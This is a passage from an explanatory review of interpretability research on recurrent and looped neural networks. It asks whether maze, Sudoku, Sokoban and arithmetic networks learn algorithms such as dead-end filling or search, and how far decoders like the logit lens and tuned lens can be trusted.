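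In the twelve-cell maze, G's only neighbour is C, and G is neither start nor goal, so its mark towards C is 0 after one step, whatever it was before. So is H's mark towards D, for the same reason. After the second step, D's mark towards C is also 0, which leaves C with a single 1, from B, so C drops off the path. If every mark starts at 1, the picture shrinks from the dead ends inward, as in filling. If the marks start at other values, they still become correct, because the correction begins at the dead ends and spreads from there.

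This procedure makes the same mistake with loops. When the wall between G and H is open, a 1 from B enters the ring at C and travels around it in both directions. All four cells then receive a 1 from two sides and stay in the picture.

Nobody has shown that Bansal and colleagues' networks store such marks, but with 128 numbers per pixel they have plenty of room to do so. The example shows that recovery from a foreign state is evidence against only the simplest version of dead-end filling.

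### Making the same mistakes

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison so far in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. They took two trained networks from earlier work, each with about 780,000 weights. The first, which they call DT-Net, is the best maze network of Bansal and colleagues. The second, PI-Net, is an implicit network from Anil and colleagues, which uses a numerical solver to look for a fixed point of the block.

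Both networks had trained only on 9×9 mazes that had no loops and whose start was a dead end. Earlier tests had made the mazes larger but kept these two features. Knutson and colleagues changed each feature separately.

They created loops by removing each remaining wall between neighbouring points of the grid with a fixed probability. Accuracy, which now meant finding a shortest path, fell rapidly as this probability rose above zero, and running DT-Net for more than 30 iterations didn't help. In mazes with loops, its output contained the loops. The researchers then wrote a program for dead-end filling and compared its output with DT-Net's on 143,000 mazes that varied in size and number of loops. The outputs were identical on 98.8% of the mazes, including many where both were wrong.

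Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared successes because fewer methods produce them. When a network's output is equally likely under two hypotheses, it can't shift the odds between them:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the output if the network fills dead ends) / (probability of the output if it uses another method)

A loop-free maze has only one path from start to goal, so every correct method outputs the same answer. Correct answers on these mazes, however many there are, can't show whether a network is filling in dead ends or running breadth-first search.

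In the twelve-cell maze with the ring, dead-end filling always outputs the same ten cells, and a correct breadth-first search never does. Even an unreliable search would rarely produce them by accident. If it always marked the path and added any of the six other cells at random, it could produce 2⁶ = 64 outputs, only one of which matches. Dead-end filling would then be 64 times as likely as this search to produce the matching output, and similar matches on other mazes would multiply that fraction.

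The 98.8% figure also covers mazes in which agreement is less informative. In loop-free mazes, any correct method would agree with dead-end filling. At the other extreme, when most walls are gone, there are few dead ends, and a network that marked every open cell would also nearly match. The most informative mazes have a few loops and many dead ends. But Knutson and colleagues describe DT-Net's agreement as near perfect across the whole range, so the extremes don't seem to be responsible for the result.

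Training on loop-free mazes doesn't force every network to make this mistake. Knutson and colleagues trained a simpler implicit network, IT-Net, on loop-free 9×9 mazes, and it solved mazes with loops better than their other networks trained on such mazes. In one example it found a shortest path, and in another it found a valid path of length 11 where the shortest had length 8. A network can therefore learn from loop-free mazes and still output a single route through a maze with loops, which makes DT-Net's tendency to output the filled-in picture more informative about DT-Net itself.

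Identical outputs don't show that the network follows the same steps as the program, because the procedure with marks in both directions would match the program just as often. Knutson and colleagues therefore say that DT-Net "emulates" dead-end filling, and describe a match between intermediate steps as a stronger form of agreement. They cite *Algorithm Design for Learned Algorithms* (2023), by Schwarzschild, McLeish and colleagues, as some evidence for that stronger form.

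PI-Net's pictures matched the program's much less often. They usually looked like those of dead-end filling, but in large mazes or mazes with many loops, pieces of the marked corridors were missing. The comparison counts a picture as different if one pixel differs, so the score can be low even when the pictures are very similar. Knutson and colleagues conclude that PI-Net also approximates dead-end filling, but less successfully.

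### A start with more than one neighbour

The other change seems harmless, because dead-end filling works however many open neighbours the start has. If we move the start in the twelve-cell maze from A to B, which has three open neighbours, the algorithm now closes A in the first round along with G, H and I, and ends with the correct path, B F J K L.

It mattered to both networks. Knutson and colleagues tested 100 mazes of each size, without loops, and let the start be almost anywhere.

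| Test mazes | Dead-end filling | DT-Net | PI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9, start at a dead end | solves all | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Up to 99×99, start at a dead end | solves all | 1.00 with 3,000 iterations | nearly perfect on smaller mazes, lower above 59×59 |
| 9×9, start almost anywhere | solves all | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| With loops, start at a dead end | keeps the loops | keeps the loops | keeps most of them, with gaps |

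The fall from 1.00 to 0.72 understates the problem, because some of the randomly chosen starts were still dead ends. If a fifth of the starts were dead ends, and DT-Net solved all of those mazes, its accuracy on the rest would be (0.72 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.65. Both networks were less accurate when the start had more neighbours.

This rules out the claim that DT-Net has learned dead-end filling as a general algorithm. It also rules out the same claim for breadth-first search, depth-first search and the procedure with marks in both directions, since all of them work from any start. The failure shows that the network's method depends on a feature that every training maze happened to share, but it isn't evidence for a rival algorithm.

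Two details suggest that the fault lies near the start. The share of failures stayed about the same as mazes got larger, whereas a fault in how the network handles corridors should cause more failures in mazes with more corridors. The mistakes were also often in or right beside the start cell, although sometimes large parts of the path were missing.

A nearly correct version of dead-end filling could fail like this in at least two ways. The network might detect the start, and protect it from being filled, partly by the walls on three sides of it. A start without those walls could lose that protection once its side branches had been filled, and filling would then remove pixels from the path, beginning at that end. Or the network might treat every open cell next to the start as part of the path. This is always right for a dead-end start, which has only one way out, but with three open neighbours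 it would add pixels outside the path. Knutson and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the failures, and nobody has tested these explanations.

Which network seems to have learned the algorithm better also depends on which change is tested. DT-Net imitates dead-end filling far more exactly on mazes with loops, but PI-Net comes closer to the algorithm's perfect record when the start can be almost anywhere.

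PI-Net's results on large mazes also depend on its solver. It failed on every 49×49 maze when the solver's memory setting was 40, the value its original code appears to use. The solver may not have reached the fixed point, so this failure is weak evidence about the learned weights. Knutson and colleagues raised the setting to 1,000 for their tests.

The researchers conclude that such networks "partially" learn an algorithm for mazes, by which they mean a correct, interpretable algorithm that scales to harder problems. DT-Net comes close on mazes that resemble its training mazes in everything but size, but its behavior on other mazes doesn't follow from the algorithm's description.

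### Learning a different goal, and adding loops to the training

Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failures on loops may be a case of goal misgeneralization, in which a system remains competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal that coincided with the intended one in training. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines a standard example, in which a simulated mouse trains in mazes where the cheese is always near the top right corner. In mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse may reach a square where one direction leads to the cheese and the other to the corner, and if it goes skilfully to the corner, it has learned the wrong goal.

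DT-Net was meant to mark the shortest path. In a maze without loops, marking every cell outside the dead-end branches gives the same result. In mazes with loops, the results differ, and DT-Net marks all the cells outside dead-end branches almost perfectly. The researchers wonder whether such networks learn the simplest algorithm that fits the training data. IT-Net's valid routes through loops suggest that a network's design also influences which algorithm it learns among those that fit the data.

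The failures with unusual starts fit this description less well, because the two goals still agree in those cases and DT-Net achieves neither. They look more like a loss of competence, perhaps because the network relies on a shortcut. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* describes how a maze network might memorize solutions to patterns that recur across mazes, and warns that such heuristics can be hard to distinguish from real search.

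If the training mazes cause the mistake with loops, adding loops to them should help. Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9×9 mazes in which each spare wall had a fixed chance of being open, and tested them on 1,000 mazes for each combination of size and loop frequency. They compared DT-Net, IT-Net and a 30-layer feed-forward network.

Removing each wall in the training mazes with even a 1% chance raised overall accuracy sharply, especially for DT-Net. A 9×9 maze has 25 grid points and 40 possible passages between neighbours, of which a loop-free maze uses 24. The other 16 are walls, so at 1% each, about 1 − 0.99¹⁶ = 15% of the training mazes contain a loop. The researchers think the jump may mean that DT-Net had switched to a different class of algorithms, which can handle loops.

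The researchers couldn't identify such an algorithm. Networks trained on mazes with more frequent loops did better overall but extrapolated less well to larger mazes. DT-Net trained without loops solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly but made systematic mistakes on other kinds. The retrained networks made fewer mistakes, but their outputs were less consistent and matched no known method. Performance generally declined as the test mazes became less like the training mazes, but the researchers found no other clear pattern in which sizes and loop frequencies the networks could handle. They wrote that it was hard to say with confidence that any of the networks behaved algorithmically.

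So the network that made the most predictable mistakes was the easiest to match with an algorithm, and training that removed those mistakes also removed the match. Dead-end filling may suit a convolutional network unusually well, since each decision to close a cell depends only on its neighbours. To find the shortest of several paths, a network instead has to compare the lengths of routes that may separate early and meet again far away.

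Another way to get a network to run a chosen algorithm is to teach it the steps. *When Intermediate Supervision Doesn’t Help* reports an experiment in which recurrent convolutional networks learned to reproduce systematic search strategies modelled on classical algorithms, and did so on test mazes too. Yet they did worse on every test of generalization than networks trained only on the final answer. Whichever strategy they had learned, their performance collapsed on mazes with a different layout of connections, even though the algorithm they imitated could have solved those mazes.

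## Can the traces of puzzle-solving networks be read as search?

Knutson and colleagues could compare a maze network with dead-end filling because that algorithm is short and predicts every pixel of the output. No procedure that simple solves chess puzzles or hard Sudokus. Programs for these tasks usually search, meaning they try an option, work out what follows, and go back to try another if it fails. Several researchers have interpreted the traces of puzzle-solving networks as this kind of search. Checking their interpretations requires knowing what a search must keep in memory and whether the network keeps it.

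### A chess trace that starts blank

The third task in Schwarzschild and colleagues' 2021 experiments was to find the best move in chess puzzles from the online server Lichess. The network receives the position of every piece and gives each of the 64 squares a confidence between zero and one. The two squares with the highest confidence are the start and end of its move. The researchers trained the network on 600,000 puzzles with difficulty ratings below 1,385 and tested it on harder ones. Extra iterations helped, but less than they did on running sums or mazes.

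In the published trace, Black is to move. After the first iteration, the confidence is the same on every square, and the readouts hardly change through iteration 14. At iteration 15, the network gives higher confidence to the rook on d8 and several squares the rook could move to. It also gives higher confidence to a queen move from e5 to h2 that would check the white king. Over the following iterations, confidence concentrates first on the rook and then on the rook's destination.

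Schwarzschild and colleagues found this trace much harder to relate to a known algorithm than the other two, partly because a search through so many positions is hard to visualize. The output format also makes the trace hard to read as search. A chess program that searches examines a move, the opponent's reply, its own next move and so on, but the readout has only one number for each square of the current board, so it can't show replies. Confidence spread over several rook moves could come from a network that is comparing lines of play, or equally from one that has identified a promising rook but not yet a square to move it to.

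The limited reach of the filters can't explain the blank period, although it explained much of the running-sum trace. By the same formula as before, a readout after one iteration can draw on squares up to eight away, which covers the whole board. The hidden state must have kept changing during the first 14 iterations, because this network receives its input only once and its block always turns the same state into the same result. If the state had stopped changing by iteration 14, no move could have appeared at iteration 15. The output layers, which were trained only on final states, didn't reveal these earlier changes.

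### Two states and up to sixteen graded stages

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, made bolder claims about traces. Their network, usually called HRM, has two hidden states, each with its own four-layer transformer block:

low ← f_L(low, high, input), at every step

high ← f_H(high, low), after every T steps

The output layers take only the high-level state as input. In the released version, each cycle has two low-level updates (T = 2) and one high-level update. Two cycles make up one stage, so a stage contains four low-level updates and two high-level updates, totalling 24 layers of computation. The network runs for up to 16 stages. Training uses deep supervision, which compares the answer at every stage with the finished solution.

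Wang and colleagues intended the high-level state for slow, abstract planning and the low-level state for fast, detailed work. They trained separate networks on three kinds of puzzle, with about 1,000 examples per task before augmentation. The tasks were finding the shortest path in 30×30 mazes, inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid (ARC), and solving a collection of Sudokus called Sudoku-Extreme. A fast conventional solver, tdoku, has to undo an average of 22 guesses per puzzle on Sudoku-Extreme, compared with 0.45 on a recent set of handmade Sudokus. HRM solved 55% of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles.

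To see how the network reached its answers, the researchers decoded an answer after every low-level step. The output layers read only the high-level state, so the researchers first applied the four-layer high-level block once more, to both current states, and decoded the result. The network itself doesn't make that update in the middle of a cycle, so some of the pictures show answers from high-level states it never entered. The extra pass through the block may also have computed part of those answers.

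Wang and colleagues interpreted the traces differently for each task. In mazes, the network seemed to explore several paths at once, eliminate those that were blocked or inefficient, draw a rough solution and then refine it. In Sudoku, it appeared to back up when it hit a dead end, in a way that resembled depth-first search. In ARC, it seemed to make small changes that steadily improved the grid, which they compared to hill climbing. They concluded that the model probably chooses an effective strategy for each task. They called for further research into its algorithms, saying a definitive answer was beyond the scope of their paper.

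### What depth-first search has to remember

*G-RRM* (2026) describes the standard version of this search for Sudoku. The solver fills an empty cell with a digit that breaks no rule and continues. If some empty cell has no possible digit, the solver undoes its most recent choice and tries an alternative. If the puzzle has a solution, this procedure eventually finds it.

Suppose the solver has already chosen 3 for cell A, and cell B could be 2 or 5.

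| Step | A | B | C | D | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | – | – | – | records that B could be 2 or 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | – | – | tries 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 1 | fills two cells that now have only one option |
| 4 | 3 | – | – | – | finds a cell with no possible digit and returns to B |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | – | – | tries 5 |

At step 4 the solver needs a stored choice point recording that B was the last cell where it had an option and that 5 is still untried. It has to erase everything that followed from the 2, here C and D, but keep A, which came earlier. B will never be 2 again as long as A stays 3 and nothing before A changes.

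In their Sudoku pictures, Wang and colleagues mark the cells that break a rule and the cells that changed since the previous step. They call it backtracking when a wrong digit later changes. But changing a digit is only one part of returning to an earlier choice. The pictures don't identify any choice point, and the researchers don't report whether the digits that followed from a choice disappeared together, whether the digits placed before it stayed, or whether the network avoided combinations that had already failed.

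The red cells in the pictures also count against a literal reading. They mark digits in HRM's readouts that break a rule, and the depth-first solver above never writes such digits. A method that starts with a full grid and keeps changing conflicting digits would produce both red cells and reversals, without any memory of earlier choices.

The readouts are a poor place to look for depth-first search because deep supervision penalizes the network for displaying a tentative digit that it will later erase. A network could keep a search in its hidden states and still output its best current estimate for all 81 cells. Neither the absence of a visible choice point nor the presence of changing digits therefore settles whether the network is searching.

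The number of steps provides a rough check. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that a well-trained HRM sometimes solves difficult Sudokus in as few as two to four stages, or 8 to 16 low-level updates. If the network explored one branch at a time and undid at most one guess per update, it could not undo 22 guesses in that time. This suggests that the network, if it searches, either follows several branches at once or makes few wrong guesses. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the quickly solved puzzles may need fewer guesses than average, and a solver that made better deductions than tdoku would guess less often.

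Ge and colleagues compared HRM to an image generator that learns to turn a noisy picture directly into a clean one. During training, gradients don't pass between HRM's stages, so each stage learns to turn whatever state it receives into the finished answer and isn't trained to prepare a useful state for later stages. They also replaced HRM's two blocks, the planner and the worker, with a single eight-layer block and got similar performance in less than half the training time. The division therefore seems unnecessary for solving the puzzles, which removes one reason to expect a search organised by a high-level plan.

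### Sudden solutions

*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, by Ren and Liu, examines HRM one puzzle at a time. Averaged over many Sudokus, the network's error falls smoothly from stage to stage. But on a single puzzle, the error usually drops quickly to a moderate level and stays there for many stages. If it then falls to zero, it does so within a stage or two.

The average number of wrong cells can fall gradually even if the network solves each puzzle in a single stage. Suppose four puzzles each have 20 wrong cells until the network solves them, at stages 2, 5, 9 and 13 respectively. The average falls from 20 to 15, 10, 5 and then 0 at those stages.

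Ren and Liu also plotted the path of the hidden state in two dimensions. In some runs it settled at a point where the answer was wrong. In others it stayed near such a point for several stages before jumping to the correct solution. These false fixed points, as Ren and Liu call them, are examples of attractors, which *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) defines as long-run outcomes towards which repeated updates draw nearby states. In one puzzle with a false fixed point, the network found the solution in one or two stages when they started it from states closer to the correct attractor. From states closer to the false one, it remained stuck for many stages or never got out.

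They then counted how often a digit appeared more than once in a row, column or box. This count was slightly lower near the false attractor than in the surrounding region, so a process that only reduced conflicts could get trapped there. But they thought it premature to say that HRM minimises conflicts. They concluded that the network resembles someone guessing more than someone reasoning, because it adopts the first fixed point it encounters and most of its stages make no visible progress.

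Sudden success alone isn't evidence against search. In the example with cells A to D, the error would also stay high while the solver explored the wrong branch, then fall quickly once it tried 5 and could fill in the remaining cells. The benefit of repeated attempts is also weak evidence against search. Ren and Liu renamed the digits of each puzzle in nine ways, ran the network on every version and took a majority vote among the runs that had halted, which raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. They reasoned that the number of attempts should matter less for deliberate reasoning than for guessing. However, a depth-first solver that tries low digits first and has a time limit would also benefit from renaming, because some versions would put the right digit early in the order.

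The network's failures on easy puzzles are harder to reconcile with depth-first search. Ren and Liu gave HRM completed Sudokus with one row or even one digit removed. It sometimes found the answer and then changed it, and it kept its solution stable on only about 75% of such puzzles. More rarely, it got a puzzle with one empty cell wrong at every stage, sometimes changing supplied digits. On a puzzle with one empty cell, a depth-first solver would have at most nine digits to try and would never change the supplied ones.

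The network's failures on nearly full grids rule out depth-first search as a general method that it applies to any Sudoku. The network could still use a narrower procedure, since its training set contained only very hard puzzles and nothing like a nearly full grid. When Ren and Liu added simplified copies of the training puzzles, these failures disappeared, while accuracy on hard puzzles rose only from 55.0% to 59.9%.

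### Running the network for 512 stages

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which uses one two-layer network for both kinds of update. The best version solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme with 5 million weights, compared with 55.0% for HRM, which has 27 million. She interpreted HRM's "high-level" state as the current answer in encoded form, and applying the output layers to it gives a recognisable grid. She interpreted the other state as working memory, and decoding it directly doesn't give a solution.

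On this view, the network carries a complete proposed solution from stage to stage and revises it. A depth-first search would have to keep its list of untried options somewhere else, most naturally in the working memory. Accuracy fell to 71.9% when Jolicoeur-Martineau carried only one state between stages, so a separate memory is useful, but that result doesn't show what the memory contains.

In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two trained TRMs on 1,000 very hard Sudokus for 512 stages instead of the usual 16. One model used attention and the other used a simpler way of combining cells.

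| | Solved by stage 16 | Solved by stage 512 | Share of initial failures solved later |
|---|---|---|---|
| With attention | 59.2% | 87.5% | 69.4% |
| Without attention | 74.4% | 91.9% | 68.4% |

So most apparent failures were unfinished runs. In the network with attention, half of the late solutions came after stage 62. That network solved 875 puzzles at some point. It kept 859 of them solved from then on, and it lost the other 16 but had solved them again by the end.

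Krishna and colleagues confirmed the sudden jumps in these runs without relying on the decoded grid, by measuring how much the answer state changed at each stage relative to its size. For puzzles solved after stage 16, the typical change rose from 0.24 just before the solution to 0.88 at the stage that produced it. In 99.3% of these puzzles, the solving stage changed the answer state more than any earlier stage did. Many earlier stages also changed the decoded digits, but they changed the state much less. The working memory, by contrast, changed strongly throughout the long wait before the solution, and its largest change came at the solving stage in only 35% of cases. The network was therefore active while the error stayed flat, and it could in principle have been carrying out a search in its working memory.

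The network's failures also make a conventional search less likely. Wang and colleagues rated each puzzle's difficulty by the number of guesses that tdoku has to undo, so a network that searched in a similar way should have more trouble with higher-rated puzzles. But the puzzles it failed to solve in 512 stages were rated no harder than the others, and their median rating was slightly lower. The comparison is limited because all 1,000 puzzles came from a list of especially hard ones, and a network might try the options in a different order from tdoku.

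The states of the unsolved runs were also still changing strongly at stage 512, whereas a run stuck at a false fixed point would have stopped changing. In HRM, Ren and Liu had seen some runs settle on a wrong answer and others wander. False fixed points do exist, but they don't account for most of the long-lasting failures in this TRM.

Solving time does follow difficulty in a different iterative network. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) grades Sudokus by how many rounds a simple solver needs. In each round, the solver fills every cell whose digit is forced, or receives one correct digit as a hint if there are none. The number of updates the network needed correlated strongly with the number of rounds (rank correlation 0.85). This is consistent with a chain of deductions in which each makes the next possible, which involves no guesses to undo. The correlation is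 only suggestive, because puzzles with longer chains may take longer by other methods too. A second version of the network, with a different recursive design, solved 80% of the puzzles at its first stage, so not all networks that learn Sudoku show this relation.

*Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) describes an unambiguous search that uses a TRM. A separate program alters the model's input puzzle, using alternative digits that the model ranked highly, and checks each candidate solution against the rules of Sudoku. The options and the order in which the program tries them are on record, so nobody has to infer them from a series of grids.

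### Changing the states of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, intervened in HRM's two states. They summarize Ren and Liu as arguing that HRM is a "structured guesser", but conclude that it gradually refines a solution specific to the puzzle, taking account of the rules. Their evidence for gradual refinement in Sudoku is that the number of wrong cells, averaged over 500 puzzles, falls steadily over 16 stages. As the example with four puzzles shows, the average could also fall this way if puzzles were solved suddenly at different times.

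The interventions give more evidence about where the solution is. In one experiment, Rodrigues and Kang replaced one state with the corresponding state from a run on a different puzzle. The table shows the effect of doing this at stage 4, counting from zero. It gives the percentage-point change in the share of correct cells for Sudoku, and in the share of outputs that contain a valid path for mazes.

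| State replaced | Sudoku | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| High-level | −60.6 | −0.8 |
| Low-level | −2.3 | −43.2 |

In Sudoku, the high-level state carries the evolving solution, and replacing it with the state from another puzzle pushes the output towards that puzzle's given digits. In mazes, the low-level state carries the path for most of the run, and the high-level state matters mainly at the end. So the two states don't have fixed roles as planner and worker.

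When Rodrigues and Kang froze HRM's low-level state from the second stage onward, its Sudoku accuracy hardly changed, but freezing the high-level state lowered it by 9.1 percentage points. If HRM stores untried options between stages, they are probably in the high-level state, along with the solution. Rodrigues and Kang also moved high-level states between stages of the same run. Inserting a later state at an earlier stage improved accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points, and inserting an earlier state at a later stage reduced it by 0.2 to 0.6. They took this as support for steady refinement, but a search would also benefit from starting with some options already eliminated, so the result doesn't distinguish refinement from search.

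HRM shows little gradual refinement on mazes. The share of outputs with a valid path rose from 24.7% at the first recorded stage to 88.7% after one more update, then levelled off near 93%. Any exploration and elimination of paths must therefore happen mostly within about two stages, or 48 layers. The shortest paths in these mazes are more than 110 cells long, so a search that advanced one cell per layer would need over 110 layers to get from start to goal, or over 55 if it started from both ends. HRM must either cover more than one cell per layer, which attention allows, or use a method that doesn't follow the corridors cell by cell. Dead-end filling, for example, would also produce several candidate routes that narrow to one, so we can't tell from the pictures which it does.

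Rodrigues and Kang next tested whether HRM uses the information a search would be expected to need. A Sudoku solver that backtracks, for example, has to detect conflicts. Using either state, probes could classify whether a cell's current digit broke a rule in its row, column or box with 87 to 88% accuracy. Across Sudoku, mazes and ARC, probes could decode many such quantities with about 90% accuracy. The researchers then removed the direction each probe relied on from the hidden state. This changed performance very little, and no more than removing a random direction did.

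They also tried a richer description of the states, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to express a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Deleting the 50 most active features reduced the share of correct Sudoku cells by 3.63 percentage points, and deleting 50 random features reduced it by 3.40. The features therefore affected accuracy, but the most active ones mattered about as much as randomly chosen ones.

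HRM may still use information about conflicts. It may encode them in many directions at once, so that removing one direction has little effect. But the probes don't show that the network detects a dead end and then backtracks, because no evidence links the decoded conflict to the change that follows.

Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) make the same distinction between observational and causal evidence in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*. They decoded the outputs of HRM and TRM into grids before the run, after the first stage and at the end, and found much of the solution's structure already present after the first stage. They used these grids, which they call observational, to choose which part of the run to examine, and based their causal claims on experiments in which they changed the hidden states.

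In their main experiment, they added noise to the hidden state at one cell and measured how much of the resulting change stayed nearby. For HRM's high-level state in mazes, 37% of the change stayed within one cell along the path, compared with 2.6% for a random neighbourhood of the same size. In Sudoku, 37% stayed in the same 3×3 box, compared with 11%. Wang and colleagues had associated this state with abstract planning, but the changes it makes are rather local. They can spread more widely over repeated updates. Local changes would suit a method that repairs conflicts box by box, but this measurement can't identify the rule that produces them.

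The comparison with hill climbing has had less scrutiny for ARC. Hill climbing requires a score and a series of changes that each improve it, and Wang and colleagues didn't identify a score that HRM computes. Rodrigues and Kang used only probes and feature removal on these puzzles, because the tasks vary so much that the effects of replacing whole states would be hard to interpret.

### A Sokoban network whose plans researchers could change

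Researchers followed a search-like trace much further into the network in Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable, and planning ahead helps. Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent convolutional network for such games in 2019. It runs its layers several times before each move and carries its hidden state over to the next move. It learned by trial and error from rewards, and nobody taught it to plan or gave it a search procedure.

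The first evidence of planning came from the network's behavior. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban*, confirmed that the network solves more levels when it gets extra computation before its first move. They also noticed that it often paces in circles early in a level. Much of the pacing disappeared when they provided the extra computation at the start, which suggests that the network had used those moves for computation.

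Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, then trained probes to decode what the network was computing. For every square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, the predictions form a map of intended routes that can be drawn after each pass through the layers. The routes grew from the boxes and from the targets, and sometimes changed course when they met an obstacle. Bush and colleagues compared this to a search that works from both ends and on several boxes in parallel.

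So far this is the same kind of evidence as the HRM pictures, except that it comes from probes instead of the output layers. The researchers then changed the plan by adding the probes' directions to the hidden state at chosen squares to encode a different route. The player usually took that route, even when it was longer than the one it would have chosen. The decoded quantities in the Sokoban network therefore influence what the player does, whereas in HRM, removing the directions found by probes had no more effect than removing random ones.

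*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque et al., 2025) traced the process to the weights. Each channel of the network's hidden state holds one number per square, and the paper found that particular channels stand for particular directions of movement. For instance, a high value at a square in the "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The filters that connect these channels shift activity one square in the matching direction, so repeated passes extend a route forwards from a box and backwards from a target.

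The weights also show how the network changes a route. At an obstacle, the network writes negative values into the channels. The same filters carry these values back along the route, erasing its last few squares so that an alternative can grow. The researchers call this a form of backtracking. Unlike the depth-first search described above, it spreads from square to square without a stored list of untried options. Their account covers only part of the network, but it identifies which numbers represent the plan, which weights extend it and what shortens it.

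## Does an early output show what the network has worked out?

A trace shows hidden states only through a decoder, usually the network's own output layers and sometimes a probe. The trace can mislead in three ways. Output layers trained only on final states may decode earlier ones incorrectly. Training that scores intermediate outputs pushes a network to produce a good guess at every stage, whatever it is computing. The decoded answer can also stay the same while the hidden state keeps changing.

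### Two decoders, one hidden state

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn, a looped transformer with 3.5 billion weights, on ordinary text. Two layers process the input, a block of four layers runs repeatedly, and two more layers, called the coda, prepare the prediction. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu and colleagues looked for signs that Huginn works through arithmetic in steps without writing them down. They asked it questions such as (9 + 8) × 2, told it to give only the answer, and ran 16 iterations. It answered 19% correctly.

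The researchers decoded the state after each of the block's four layers with the logit lens and with the coda lens, which passes the state through the coda first. The table shows examples of the five top-ranked outputs.

| State after | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First layer of the block | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| Fourth layer of the block | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

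This pattern held over 100 questions. After the fourth layer, nearly all the top outputs from the coda lens were numbers, while almost none from the logit lens were. After the first layer, the reverse was true. Huginn normally passes only the fourth layer's output to the coda, so the coda lens's poor results on the first layer are unsurprising. The researchers suggest that the fourth layer's output has an unusual format because both the coda and the next iteration have to use it.

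The prompts may matter too. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) applied the logit lens to Huginn on eight conversational prompts, and the fourth layer's output gave the model's actual next word more probability than the other layers' outputs did.

Lu and colleagues looked for a chain of steps in 67 questions that Huginn had answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits, such as 6 and 7 in 2 × 3 + 1. If the model first computed 6 and then used it to get 7, the 6 should rise towards the top of the ranking before the 7. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few iterations, and the final result generally ranked higher. The two also changed places around iteration 6 in most examples, which might mean that the model was revising its answer, but the researchers left this to future work.

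Extra iterations also did little for Huginn's accuracy on school mathematics problems when it wasn't allowed to write out its reasoning. It solved 3.1% with 4 iterations, 4.9% with 32 and no more with 256. When it wrote out its steps, it solved 25 to 38%, depending on how strictly the researchers marked the answers. They concluded that there was little evidence of a hidden chain of reasoning, but that their tools might have missed one. Huginn may also have no reliable chain to find, since it gets four in five simple sums wrong.

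Sesodia and colleagues suggest that the choice of decoder explains part of this result, because Lu and colleagues trained no probes. In Sesodia and colleagues' own ring-walking networks, probes could decode every hop of a four-hop walk in most runs, but the logit lens showed the successive hops of an eight-hop walk in only one run for each number of iterations. In the other runs, it showed only the final answer. Someone using only the logit lens would have concluded that most of these networks skip the intermediate hops.

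Even in the run where both decoders follow the walk, they differ on nodes the walk has already passed. The output layers never give such a node more than 10% probability, but a probe can still read it for about two more iterations. The state therefore still holds earlier nodes when the output layers show only the current one.

Sesodia and colleagues did not probe Huginn, so their explanation remains a conjecture. They also point to differences in training. Huginn's number of iterations varied from one training step to the next, while each of their networks always ran for the same number. Unlike ordinary text, their task has a correct node at every step and provides training walks of every length.

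Decoding results also depend on the position in the text. Lu and colleagues decoded only the last position. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) reviews earlier work on ordinary language models that answer two-step questions without written reasoning. In such models, the linking fact often appears at the words that name the first entity, but probes at the last position rarely detect intermediate steps.

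### Training a decoder for each layer

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) showed that the logit lens can fail badly in ordinary language models. In two models, the lens's top prediction at more than half of the layers was often the word the model had received as input. In a third model, the lens systematically favoured some words over others until the end of the network.

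Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a small trained translator for each layer. If h is the hidden state after layer ℓ, the two methods are

logit lens: output(h)

tuned lens: output(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)

The matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ convert the state into the format that the output layer takes as input. Training adjusts them to bring the decoded prediction as close as possible to the network's final prediction, while the network's own weights stay fixed. Because the target is the network's prediction and not the correct answer, training doesn't reward them for encoding facts that the network hasn't learned. The resulting predictions were much closer to the final ones at every depth.

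However, the translator may do some of the network's computation itself. Suppose a hidden state records only that the text mentions the Eiffel Tower, and the network looks up the city ten layers later. If the final prediction after such texts is usually "Paris", the translator could learn to turn "Eiffel Tower" directly into "Paris", and the trace would show the answer ten layers too early. Although a translator made of a matrix and a vector can't carry out a long calculation, it can perform a lookup like this one.

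The tuned lens is also better suited to finding early signs of the answer than intermediate steps. On a four-hop walk, a translator for the second iteration would learn to predict the final node, as far as the state allows, rather than the node the walk has reached by then. Finding the intermediate nodes would still require probes trained to recognize them.

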